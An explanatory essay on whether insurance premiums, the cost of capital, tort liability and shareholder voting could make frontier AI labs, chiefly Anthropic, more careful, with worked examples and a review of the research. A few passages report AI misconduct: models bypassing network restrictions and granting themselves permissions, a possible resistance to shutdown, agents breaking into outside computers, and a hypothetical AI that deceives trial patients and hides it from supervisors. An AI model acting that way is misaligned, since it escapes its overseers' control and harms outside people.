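# Cost of capital and insurance pricing as a route to safer frontier AI development

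## How could the price of capital or insurance make an AI lab more careful?

Companies that build advanced AI rely on shareholders and lenders for money and on insurers for protection against lawsuits. Some researchers and entrepreneurs want the price of both to depend on how safely a company works, so that careful companies pay less than careless ones. If the difference were big enough, a company would have a financial reason to take care even where no law required it.

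The proposal mainly concerns frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab trains a model by running vast amounts of data through specialised chips for weeks or months, then sells access to it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts of this business in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public.

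Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense. The company spent $8.95 billion on it in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). Revenue nearly covered operating costs in that period, leaving an operating loss of $693 million. A lab needs outside money mostly because it has to book chips and data centres years before it knows how many customers it will have. By 30 September 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $16.96 billion a quarter. The company had already raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and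 its share sale in November 2026 brought in roughly $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

People fear several kinds of harm from the AI this money funds. These include misuse, such as cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons, and accidents, such as a robot injuring workers. A model may also act outside its instructions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites Anthropic's disclosure that models had bypassed network restrictions and given themselves permissions nobody had granted. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that models might resist shutdown and that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

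### The economic terms

Much of this damage would be an externality, a harm to people outside the deal that the price doesn't reflect. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even though they had no part in buying or selling the model. The proposal aims to make the lab pay for some of that harm through the price of its capital and insurance.

The cost of capital is the yearly return that a company must offer shareholders and lenders for their money. For a loan, this is the interest rate. A lab that borrows $100 billion at 6% pays $6 billion a year in interest. If the rate is ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher, at 6.1%, the lab pays $100 million more a year. Companies do not pay interest on shares, but investors who want a higher return will pay less for each share. If buyers had paid 1% less in November 2026, Anthropic would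 have received about $0.8 billion less for the same stake.

The other price is the premium a customer pays for an insurance policy, usually every year. If a lab has a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million claim, the insurer expects to pay an average of $5 million a year, and it charges that plus its costs and a margin. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has already disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when somebody sues a company's leaders. Anthropic also disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover.

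The proposal requires risk-based pricing, which means charging each policyholder or borrower according to its own measured risk. For example, an insurer might charge $8 million to a lab that has tested its emergency shutdown and $12 million for the same cover to a lab that has not. A rising premium alone does not reward care, because the insurer may be charging every AI company more.

Moral hazard and adverse selection make it harder for insurance pricing to encourage care. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss, as when a lab drops its overnight monitoring once an insurer has agreed to pay for break-ins. Adverse selection arises when the insurer cannot tell risky buyers from safe ones, so the riskiest are the most eager to buy. If the insurer charges every lab $10 million, a lab that privately expects $15 million in claims will buy, while one that expects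 $5 million may not. The insurer then has to raise the price to cover the riskier labs, which drives away the most careful of the remaining customers.

### Five links between a price and a decision

For a price to make a lab safer, five things have to happen in order.

1. The lab does something that changes its risk. It might guard a model's files better, or test a model for longer before release.
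2. Outsiders observe it. Investors do not sit in the laboratory, so they need test results, audits or incident reports, and these are worth little if a careless lab can cheaply produce the same ones.
3. What they observe predicts losses, and in particular losses that will fall on them. A lender cares whether the lab can repay. A safeguard that protects only strangers may leave that chance where it was.
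4. The financier changes the price. An insurer eager to enter a new market, or a bank that wants the lab's next deal, may see the difference between two labs and still charge them alike.
5. The price difference is large enough to change what the lab does next.

The chain fails if any of its five links fails. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and they are surely not independent, since better audits would make it easier both to observe the lab and to predict its losses. Still, strong evidence for one link is only weak evidence that the whole chain works.

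### A worked example

Suppose a lab could run a set of safeguards for $100 million a year, and they would earn it a better risk grade, so its insurers and lenders would charge it less. If the better grade saves $60 million a year in premiums and interest, the safeguards leave the lab $40 million worse off, and a lab that looks only at money declines them. If the grade saves $150 million, the same safeguards leave the lab $50 million better off, and it adopts them. On $100 billion of debt, increasing the discount from six basis points to fifteen would raise the saving from $60 million to $150 million and change the lab's decision.

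The discount does not have to cover the full cost of the safeguards. If they also prevented $50 million a year in outages and lost customers, a discount of $60 million a year would be enough. That discount would also recover a one-time cost of $100 million in twenty months, provided the safeguards were still useful for the lab's models by then.

Grading errors, by contrast, weaken the incentive to buy safeguards. If the assessor gives the good grade to 80% of labs that have the safeguards and 20% of labs that don't, buying them raises a lab's chance of the good grade by only 60 percentage points. A $150 million discount then gives the lab an average gain of only $90 million from buying the safeguards, so it again declines to buy them.

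It also matters where the discount would come from. Let the safeguards cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Expected damage falls by $200 million a year, twice what the safeguards cost, so society should want them. But an insurer that has promised to pay at most $1 billion saves only $10 million a year in expected claims, and it cannot keep offering a discount much larger than that without losing money. Shareholders and lenders would have to supply the rest, and they will do so only as far as the damage would reach them. (A firm that could never pay the full damage has too little reason to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.)

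The proposal looks weaker for precautions that take time rather than money. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averages about $5.65 billion a month. If holding back a model reduced one month's sales by 5%, the company would lose about $280 million, well over the larger discount in the example. Anthropic also had $112.4 billion in cash in the middle of 2026, according to Mint, before the proceeds of its share sale. A company with that much cash can ignore a modest change in its cost of capital for quite a while, although Anthropic's computing commitments suggest that it will raise more money.

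Labs sometimes accept delay without a discount. Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's report on the prospectus. After the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as safety required and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times). If he means it, investors cannot easily push Anthropic into carelessness, but a discount will not make it much more careful either. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same prospectus more sceptically and concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. On that reading, a discount could help by making up part of what a careful lab loses to its rivals, but it would have to be far larger than $150 million.

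### Where the idea came from

Advocates of AI insurance often begin with the history of fire insurance in Philadelphia. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the city's closely packed wooden houses kept burning down, while owners could not judge their own fire risk and did not bear the full cost when a fire spread. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual fire insurer, owned by its policyholders. By their account, it encouraged building in brick, spread knowledge of fire prevention and improved the firefighters' equipment. When electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers paid for Underwriters' Laboratories to study them and certify products. In 1959 insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which later began rating cars on how well they protect people in a crash.

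This is advocacy, and the authors have a stake in it. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance, and Trout is a consultant to it. They credit the highway institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But the institute existed for only the last four decades of that century, and by their dating federal action began within about ten years of its founding. Insurers can therefore take credit for only part of the fall, and the size of that part is unknown. Insurers have, however, paid for safety research when they expected it to reduce their claims.

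In 2019, Clark and Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to oversee AI companies. The proposal gave financiers no role. *Both eyes open* (2023) models the incentives of such regulators. In the model, rewarding regulators for each unsafe act they catch does much worse than rewarding them for the deterrent effect of their vigilance, despite seeming efficient. This result is a warning for anyone who wants to pay private parties to monitor a lab.

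The proposal in its present form owes most to Tomei, Jain and Franklin, who published "AI Governance through Markets" in January 2025. They name four instruments: insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence. Insurance works through the premium. Due diligence, the investigation investors make before they commit money, affects the terms on which they invest. Auditors supply the information that insurers and investors need. Procurement affects the lab's sales, since a buyer as large as the US Department of Defense can refuse any supplier that does not meet its safety standards.

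All four need facts that can be compared across labs, so Tomei, Jain and Franklin recommend standardised disclosure. A lab would publish, for instance, how it divides its computing budget between training and safety work, and how often its models failed when testers attacked them. They model the effect of missing information as λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(sI), where λ is how strongly investors avoid risk, λ₀ is its value when they are fully informed, I is how much less they know than the lab does, and s is how they react to not knowing. When I is 1, investors are 1.65 times as wary as they would be with full information if s is +0.5, but only 0.61 times as wary if s is −0.5. These values are illustrative and not based on data. If s is negative, secrecy makes capital cheaper, so a careless lab gains by withholding information.

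The paper overstates its main example of investor pressure. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP lost $105 billion in market value, 55% of the total, and the paper credits investors with forcing better disclosure and governance afterwards. But to prevent the spill, investors would have had to charge BP more for capital beforehand because of the poor safety practices that the paper blames for the disaster, and it gives no evidence that they did.

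Tomei, Jain and Franklin present their instruments as an addition to regulation and do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which takes up the auditing part of their programme, argues that demand from insurers, investors and customers may spread audits through the industry, but may also be too weak because prices do not reflect some of the harm. The paper therefore treats a legal requirement for audits as a hedge, while granting that a badly designed one could burden developers without making anyone safer.

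## How much of the harm it causes would a lab or its backers pay for?

Investors, lenders and insurers charge only for losses they expect to bear. A lab pays for damage from its model if a court orders it to, if it settles a lawsuit, or if a regulator fines it. It also loses money when customers leave or when it has to hold back a release. Anthropic's prospectus concentrates on what investors could lose, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else.

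### What the law can make a lab pay

Most claims would fall under tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wronged them for compensation. In a negligence case, the lab pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If an AI-assisted attack disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to prove that the lab skipped a precaution a reasonable developer would have taken, and that the precaution would have stopped the attack. Under strict liability, the lab pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Product liability lets people claim for injuries caused by a product's defects, such as a dangerous design or inadequate warnings. Lawyers still dispute how far a chatbot's answers count as a product.

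Courts cannot trace every harm back to a lab. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines Meta releasing a model that anyone can download. If Chinese labs learn from it, OpenAI may hurry to stay ahead and cause an accident, but no court would hold Meta responsible for the accident.

Limited liability then caps what the lab's backers can lose. A shareholder who paid $1 billion for a stake can lose that $1 billion, but victims have no claim on the shareholder's other property. A lender can lose the loan, but loses less if the lab pledged chips or buildings as security, because the lender takes those ahead of people with court awards. Courts occasionally make a parent company or controlling shareholder pay too, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but ordinary investors don't need to plan for it.

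### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how much less care people take when they could not pay for all the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would do $100,000 of harm like one that would do $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way.

In the simplest version of Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident does harm L, the best choice for society minimises x + p(x)·L. A company with assets A can pay no more than A, so it minimises x + p(x)·min(L, A). When A is smaller than L, the company spends too little on care, and when A is small enough, it spends nothing. The public bears the difference between the expected harm, E[L], and the expected payment, E[min(L, A)].

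Suppose a lab has $1 trillion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion in harm. A safety measure costing $15 billion a year would halve that chance.

| | Expected yearly loss without the measure | Expected yearly loss with it | Saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $50 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion | +$10 billion |
| Lab | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | −$10 billion |

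Society should want the measure, but a lab that considers only money would decline it. If the $1 trillion includes everything that shareholders, lenders and insurers stand to lose, then $5 billion a year is also the largest combined discount they could offer without losing money. The measure would pay for itself only if the lab had at least $3 trillion at stake.

The lab would have even less financial reason to adopt a measure that made the disaster smaller. Cutting the damage from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save society $30 billion a year but save the lab nothing, since it would go bankrupt in both cases. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that if a system kills a million people and compensation bankrupts the company, additional harm makes no difference to the company's finances.

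The $1 trillion is close to the valuation people expected for Anthropic before it listed, according to CBS News. Shareholders would lose that much if the company collapsed, but victims would recover far less, because a company's market value consists mostly of profits it has yet to earn. Its cash is a better guide to what they could collect. Anthropic's cash in the middle of 2026, plus the proceeds of its share sale, comes to about $200 billion. (This counts the proceeds as $93.5 billion, the figure in Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026), which includes extra shares that the banks took up.) *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Anthropic's $200 billion would have paid for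 all of the hurricane damage but only a little over 1% of the cost of the pandemic.

Whether a lab adopts a safety measure also depends on the liability rule. Suppose the measure cost $8 billion a year instead of $15 billion. Under strict liability it would still save the lab only $5 billion, so the lab would not adopt it. Under negligence, a lab that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If courts regarded the measure as part of reasonable care, adopting it would remove the whole expected payment of $10 billion, so the lab would adopt it. Shavell found that negligence generally reduces the judgment-proof problem for this reason. But negligence requires courts to know which measures a careful lab would take, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Weil prefers strict liability partly because negligence gives a lab no reason to look for precautions that are not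 already standard.

A lab may still care about more than its own losses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors could approve the $15 billion measure on those grounds. Its lenders and insurers have no such duty, so they would have no reason to reward the decision with more than the $5 billion they save.

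### Why markets cannot price extinction

Investors have a reason to pay less for shares in a careless lab if they would be better off holding something else when disaster strikes. But human extinction would make every asset worthless, including shares in careful labs, government bonds and gold, so an investor who fears that one lab will kill everybody gains no protection by selling its shares and buying something else.

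If the careless lab creates a 1% chance of extinction this year, the expected payoff of every asset falls by the same 1%. People who took the danger seriously might save less, which could raise interest rates, but the careful labs would pay the higher rates too. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median estimate among more than 2,500 AI experts was a 5% chance of AI causing an extinction-level event.

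### The reward for being first

Competition can also lead a lab to risk losses that it would have to bear itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much the team minds losing.

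Teams that do not know anyone's capability, including their own, cut safety until the gain from a further cut equals the loss. A small cut ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to its risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

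With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose full safety. More information often increases the risk. When the two teams in the first example learn both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This complicates a programme that relies on disclosure, because shareholders want to know how advanced a lab is as well as how safe it is. Armstrong and colleagues did not model disclosure about safety, which could have a different effect.

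A financing discount raises safety very little if the prize is large. Suppose financiers give a fully safe team a discount worth a fraction b of the prize, and give less safe teams proportionally less. The teams then choose a safety level of s = μ(1/n + b)/e. With a prize of $100 billion and a discount of $150 million, b is 0.0015, and the safety level in the five-team race rises from 0.2 to 0.2015. Full safety would take a discount of $80 billion. A lab does better to give up the $150 million if doing so raises its chance of winning the $100 billion prize by more than 0.15 percentage points.

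Real labs do not compete for a single prize. thezvi judged that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, yet Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months. A lab in second place can evidently earn a lot, which weakens the incentive to neglect safety. But thezvi also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use its AI to build better AI, which looks much more like the single-prize race in the model. Anthropic also warned investors that delaying or withholding a release for safety could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

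### What labs have paid so far

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is the clearest case of a lab paying for harm. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In 2025 a judge ruled that training a model on books was lawful, but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than seven million pirated copies. A trial could have cost Anthropic hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that Anthropic paid part of the settlement from its own funds, and that OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to cover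 claims against it.

In this case, the law did make carelessness more expensive than care. Spread over seven million pirated copies, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $214 a copy, far more than most books cost. A lab that had foreseen this expense would have bought the books. That was a lawful alternative. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books, which the judge allowed.

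Few harms from AI will be this easy to charge for. The authors could find their own titles on a list, and Anthropic had enough money to pay them. Even so, the first payments went out only in November 2026, more than two years after the authors sued. By then the $1.5 billion settlement equaled about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. About 350 authors opted out, some of them because they hope to win more on their own.

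Lawsuits accusing chatbots of encouraging suicides and murders are harder to price. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers specialising in AI put the biggest companies' potential liabilities, for claims of all kinds, at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell cover, so they may have a reason to estimate high, and potential liabilities can be much larger than eventual payments, as the copyright case shows. On the other hand, AI companies may get less protection from Section 230, a 1996 US law that largely shields websites from claims over what other people post on them. A Moody's Analytics report that the article cites makes this argument on the grounds that AI companies contribute to the content themselves. A large lab could afford to compensate one family in full, so the main obstacle to making it pay in these cases is proving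 that the chatbot caused the death.

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) also broke into outside organisations' computers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of autonomy leading to unintended results. The organisations had to deal with the intrusions first, and they can recover their costs only if the lab agrees to pay or a court orders it to. The article on insurance lists the break-ins among the labs' legal risks but does not report that any lab has paid compensation. The lab itself has to investigate an incident, tighten security and perhaps delay training, and investors may mark down its shares.

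Other labs may also bear part of the cost. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. If an incident cost each of five labs $2 billion in lost business, the lab at fault would bear only a fifth of the total. Friedman would make the other labs pay whatever the lab at fault could not, to give each lab a reason to watch the others.

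### Punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore charge labs earlier, while they can still pay, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victims' losses. A lab would owe these damages when its system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have done far more.

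In Weil's example, an AI system recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. If the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Divided equally among the participants, this gives each another $20 million.

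In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says he wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. For a risk with $2 billion in expected harm, a $2 billion award achieves this only if every such risk leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion.

The lab in the earlier example leaves $40 billion of expected harm a year unpaid. If courts could charge for that harm only after a near miss, and one occurred every ten years on average, they would have to award $400 billion each time. Halving the risk would then save the lab $25 billion a year, so it would adopt the $15 billion measure. Its shareholders and lenders would also have a reason to care, because the award could fall due while the lab was still in business. But $400 billion is about twice Anthropic's cash, so a lab with Anthropic's finances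 might be unable to pay the award, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

Weil acknowledges that American courts would resist. They generally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than the victims' losses. In the drug trial, the award is 200 times the losses. He argues that state courts and legislatures both have the power to change these rules.

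Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem with less evidence, since a jury has seen how the system failed. This is only a partial answer, because a regulator can require a sensible precaution without quantifying the risk exactly, whereas changing a jury's estimate from 0.2% to 0.02% would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million. A lender would have to guess the jury's estimate years in advance.

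Weil was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who want tort law to fill gaps until regulation is in place. They worry that court-made law changes too slowly and that some developers will go ahead regardless of what they might owe. Weil accepts both concerns. He wants legislation that sets the rules before the first case, and compulsory insurance so that a more cautious insurer has to approve the risk.

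Another objection is that labs would prevent the small incidents that lead to awards but do little about the large ones. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen. He would make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk, which the jury would then have to estimate too. In a post for LawAI, he also concedes that liability works poorly for dangers that are unlikely to produce a warning. If a system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, nobody would have a reason to sue beforehand. Weil sees no strong reason to expect such a system, but grants that the possibility might call for other policies.

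## Do shareholders reward safer labs?

A lab's shareholders could make it more careful in three ways. They could pay less for its shares because they expect accidents to cost the lab money. Some could refuse to own a risky lab, which would leave fewer buyers for its shares and raise its cost of capital. Or they could keep their shares and demand more care through votes or private pressure on managers. Self-interest is enough to motivate the first, but refusing to buy a profitable share or voting for a costly safeguard usually means giving up some money for other people's benefit.

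### Share prices after accidents

Economists use event studies to measure how much an accident costs shareholders. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market. If the shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market drops 1% on the day of an explosion, the shares should drop 1.2%. If they drop 3% instead, the researchers attribute the other 1.8 percentage points to the explosion. A single estimate is unreliable because other news may have moved the shares that day, so researchers average over many accidents.

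In *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (2010), Capelle-Blancard and Laguna studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value in the two days after an explosion. Each casualty was associated with a loss of $164 million, and a release of toxic chemicals with a loss of $1 billion. Courts rarely award anything near $164 million for one victim, so investors were probably also expecting lost production, stricter rules or a damaged reputation.

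A fall of 1.3% would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $22 billion, based on its market value of about $1.66 trillion on 4 December 2026 (*Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*, 2026). Safeguards that cut the yearly chance of an accident that causes such a fall from 10% to 5% would save them an average of $1.1 billion a year. That is eleven times the $100 million cost of the safeguards in the earlier example, so shareholders should want them even if no insurer or lender offered a discount.

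AI incidents may not have the same effect. A chemical company cannot hide an explosion, whereas outsiders often learn of an AI incident only when the lab reports it. A lower share price also doesn't affect the lab's cash until it next sells shares, but it does make managers poorer. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns a stake worth more than $20 billion, so a 1.3% fall would cost each at least $260 million on paper.

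The AI break-ins of 2026 provide little evidence of how investors react. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time. Meta and Google's parent company did, but advertising brings in most of their revenue, so even a large fall in the value of their AI work might barely affect their share prices.

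### Investors who refuse to buy

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models a market in which some investors refuse to hold polluting companies. The other investors then have to hold all of those companies' shares, which exposes them to more of the polluters' risks than they would like, so they buy only at a lower price. A polluter can pay to clean up and win back the investors who refused, and it does so if the rise in its share price is worth more than the clean-up costs.

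With parameter values the three economists considered realistic, no polluter reformed unless green investors controlled more than 20% of the money. Estimates at the time put their actual share at 10% at most.

Berk and van Binsbergen reduced the effect to a short formula in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. It has three inputs: how much money refuses, how large the targeted companies are, and how closely their returns follow the rest of the market. For shares that are as volatile as the market, the extra return that a targeted company must offer is approximately

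m · w · d · (1 − ρ²)

where m is the extra return that investors normally demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. The wealth of the investors who refuse, divided by the wealth of everyone else, is w. The targeted companies' share of the whole stock market is d, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other companies.

If d is small, the remaining investors have few extra shares to absorb. If ρ is close to 1, they can make room by selling similar shares, so they want little compensation.

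Suppose a single lab is worth 2% of the stock market, which is about Anthropic's share if all listed companies together are worth $80 trillion, and that m is 5% and ρ is 0.7. The effect also grows with the square of volatility, so a lab whose shares are three times as volatile as the market would face nine times the extra cost of one whose shares are only as volatile as the market.

| Share of wealth that refuses | Extra return if the lab is as volatile as the market | Extra return if it is three times as volatile |
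|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 basis points | 5 basis points |
| 20% | 1.3 basis points | 11 basis points |
| 50% | 5 basis points | 46 basis points |

Ten per cent seems a generous guess for the share of investors who would refuse to hold a lab over safety, since many funds hold every company in an index regardless. If the lab is three times as volatile as the market, their refusal adds about five basis points to the return that other investors require. The effect on the share price depends on the gap between that return and the growth investors expect. With a gap of five percentage points, the price falls by about 1%. On a share sale the size of Anthropic's, the lab would receive about $0.8 billion less.

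That sum would pay for eight years of the safeguards, at $100 million a year. But the lab recovers the money only if the safeguards persuade the investors who shunned it to return, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed volatility. If the lab is only as volatile as the market, the loss is about $90 million, less than the safeguards cost in one year.

Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that existing green investors had too little effect on the cost of capital to change what companies do. They estimated that socially minded investors would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise that cost by more than one percentage point.

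Some evidence suggests that investors' refusal to hold a company's shares raises its cost of capital by more than the formula implies. Hong and Kacperczyk's *The Price of Sin* (2009) found that American tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares returned roughly three percentage points a year more than comparable shares, as expected if many institutions shun them. Other researchers attribute that gap to the companies' unusually high profits. Whichever explanation is right, tobacco companies went on selling tobacco. A higher cost of capital changes a company's behaviour only if it has an alternative that investors would accept.

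A higher cost of capital can also change a company's behaviour for the worse. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue found that heavy polluters polluted more when capital became more expensive for them. Cheaper capital barely changed pollution by companies that already polluted little. A company short of money tends to keep its old plant running, because cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later.

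A lab that is short of money could likewise cut its safety research and release a model early to bring in revenue. An important difference is that expensive capital could also stop a lab from buying computing power, which would slow the development of more dangerous models. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how close the lab is to running out of cash. Anthropic is far from running out. About $70 billion of its computing commitments fall due within a year, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), and it has more than $200 billion in cash after its flotation.

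### Shareholders who vote

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compared selling shares with voting them in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). Investors in their model care mainly about their own money, but some also give weight to the good of society. If most do, voting produces the best outcome for society and selling generally does not. If most are purely selfish, the others would lose any vote, so selling works better, although it usually falls short of the best outcome too.

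Voting works because each shareholder bears only a tiny part of the cost. The $15 billion safety measure discussed earlier leaves society $10 billion a year better off and the lab $10 billion a year worse off. An investor who owns a millionth of the lab would lose $10,000 a year. If that investor values each dollar of society's gain at a thousandth of a cent, the $10 billion is worth $100,000 to them, so they vote for the measure. If they sold their shares instead, somebody else would buy them and the lab would carry on much as before.

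Investors who own the whole market may have a selfish reason to vote the same way. Condon makes this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). A large fund manager owns shares in oil companies and in all the companies that a hotter climate would damage, so it may gain from making the oil companies cut their emissions.

The $15 billion measure saves the lab's own shareholders only $5 billion a year. If the disaster would also wipe $2 trillion off other listed companies, halving its 1% yearly chance saves their shareholders another $10 billion a year, so the measure just pays for itself. If other companies would lose more than that, an investor who owns an equal share of every listed company gains from the measure, even if they care only about their own returns.

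A vote could also make extinction less likely, even though share prices cannot reflect that danger.

However, an investor who owns the whole market also owns chipmakers and data-centre companies that profit when labs move quickly. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. AI shares then fell sharply, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. If investors were reacting to Amodei's call, they thought slower progress would cost these companies more than the companies would gain from the reduced danger. Diversified shareholders might therefore support better security and testing but oppose a long delay.

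Fund managers also keep little of what they would gain for their clients. If a manager that charges an annual fee of 0.05% raised the value of its clients' shares by $10 billion, it would earn $5 million more a year, and it would have to spend some of that investigating the lab. And many victims of an AI disaster would own few shares, so their losses would not appear in anybody's portfolio.

### Control of Anthropic

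Anthropic's outside shareholders have very little power to vote for more or less safety. The company's registration statement describes a single Class F share, controlled by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Class A shares sold to the public have one vote each. The founders can therefore defeat any ordinary proposal even if every other shareholder supports it. Amazon and Google, two of the largest owners, receive non-voting shares, according to thezvi. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record* reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 13%.

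Even Anthropic's founders cannot elect most of its board. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to help it balance profit against its public mission. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the board but gives it no share of the profits. According to NPR, the trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three.

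*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's aim as committing Anthropic to safety while letting investors profit. thezvi doubts that the trust will do much for safety, because its members look better suited to overseeing an ordinary company.

The trust's independence also has limits. All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. NPR puts the employees' combined stake at $232 billion, so they would have a lot to lose from a delay that investors disliked. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the founders' share loses its power after a 450-day transition, which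 begins if the group holding the share has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

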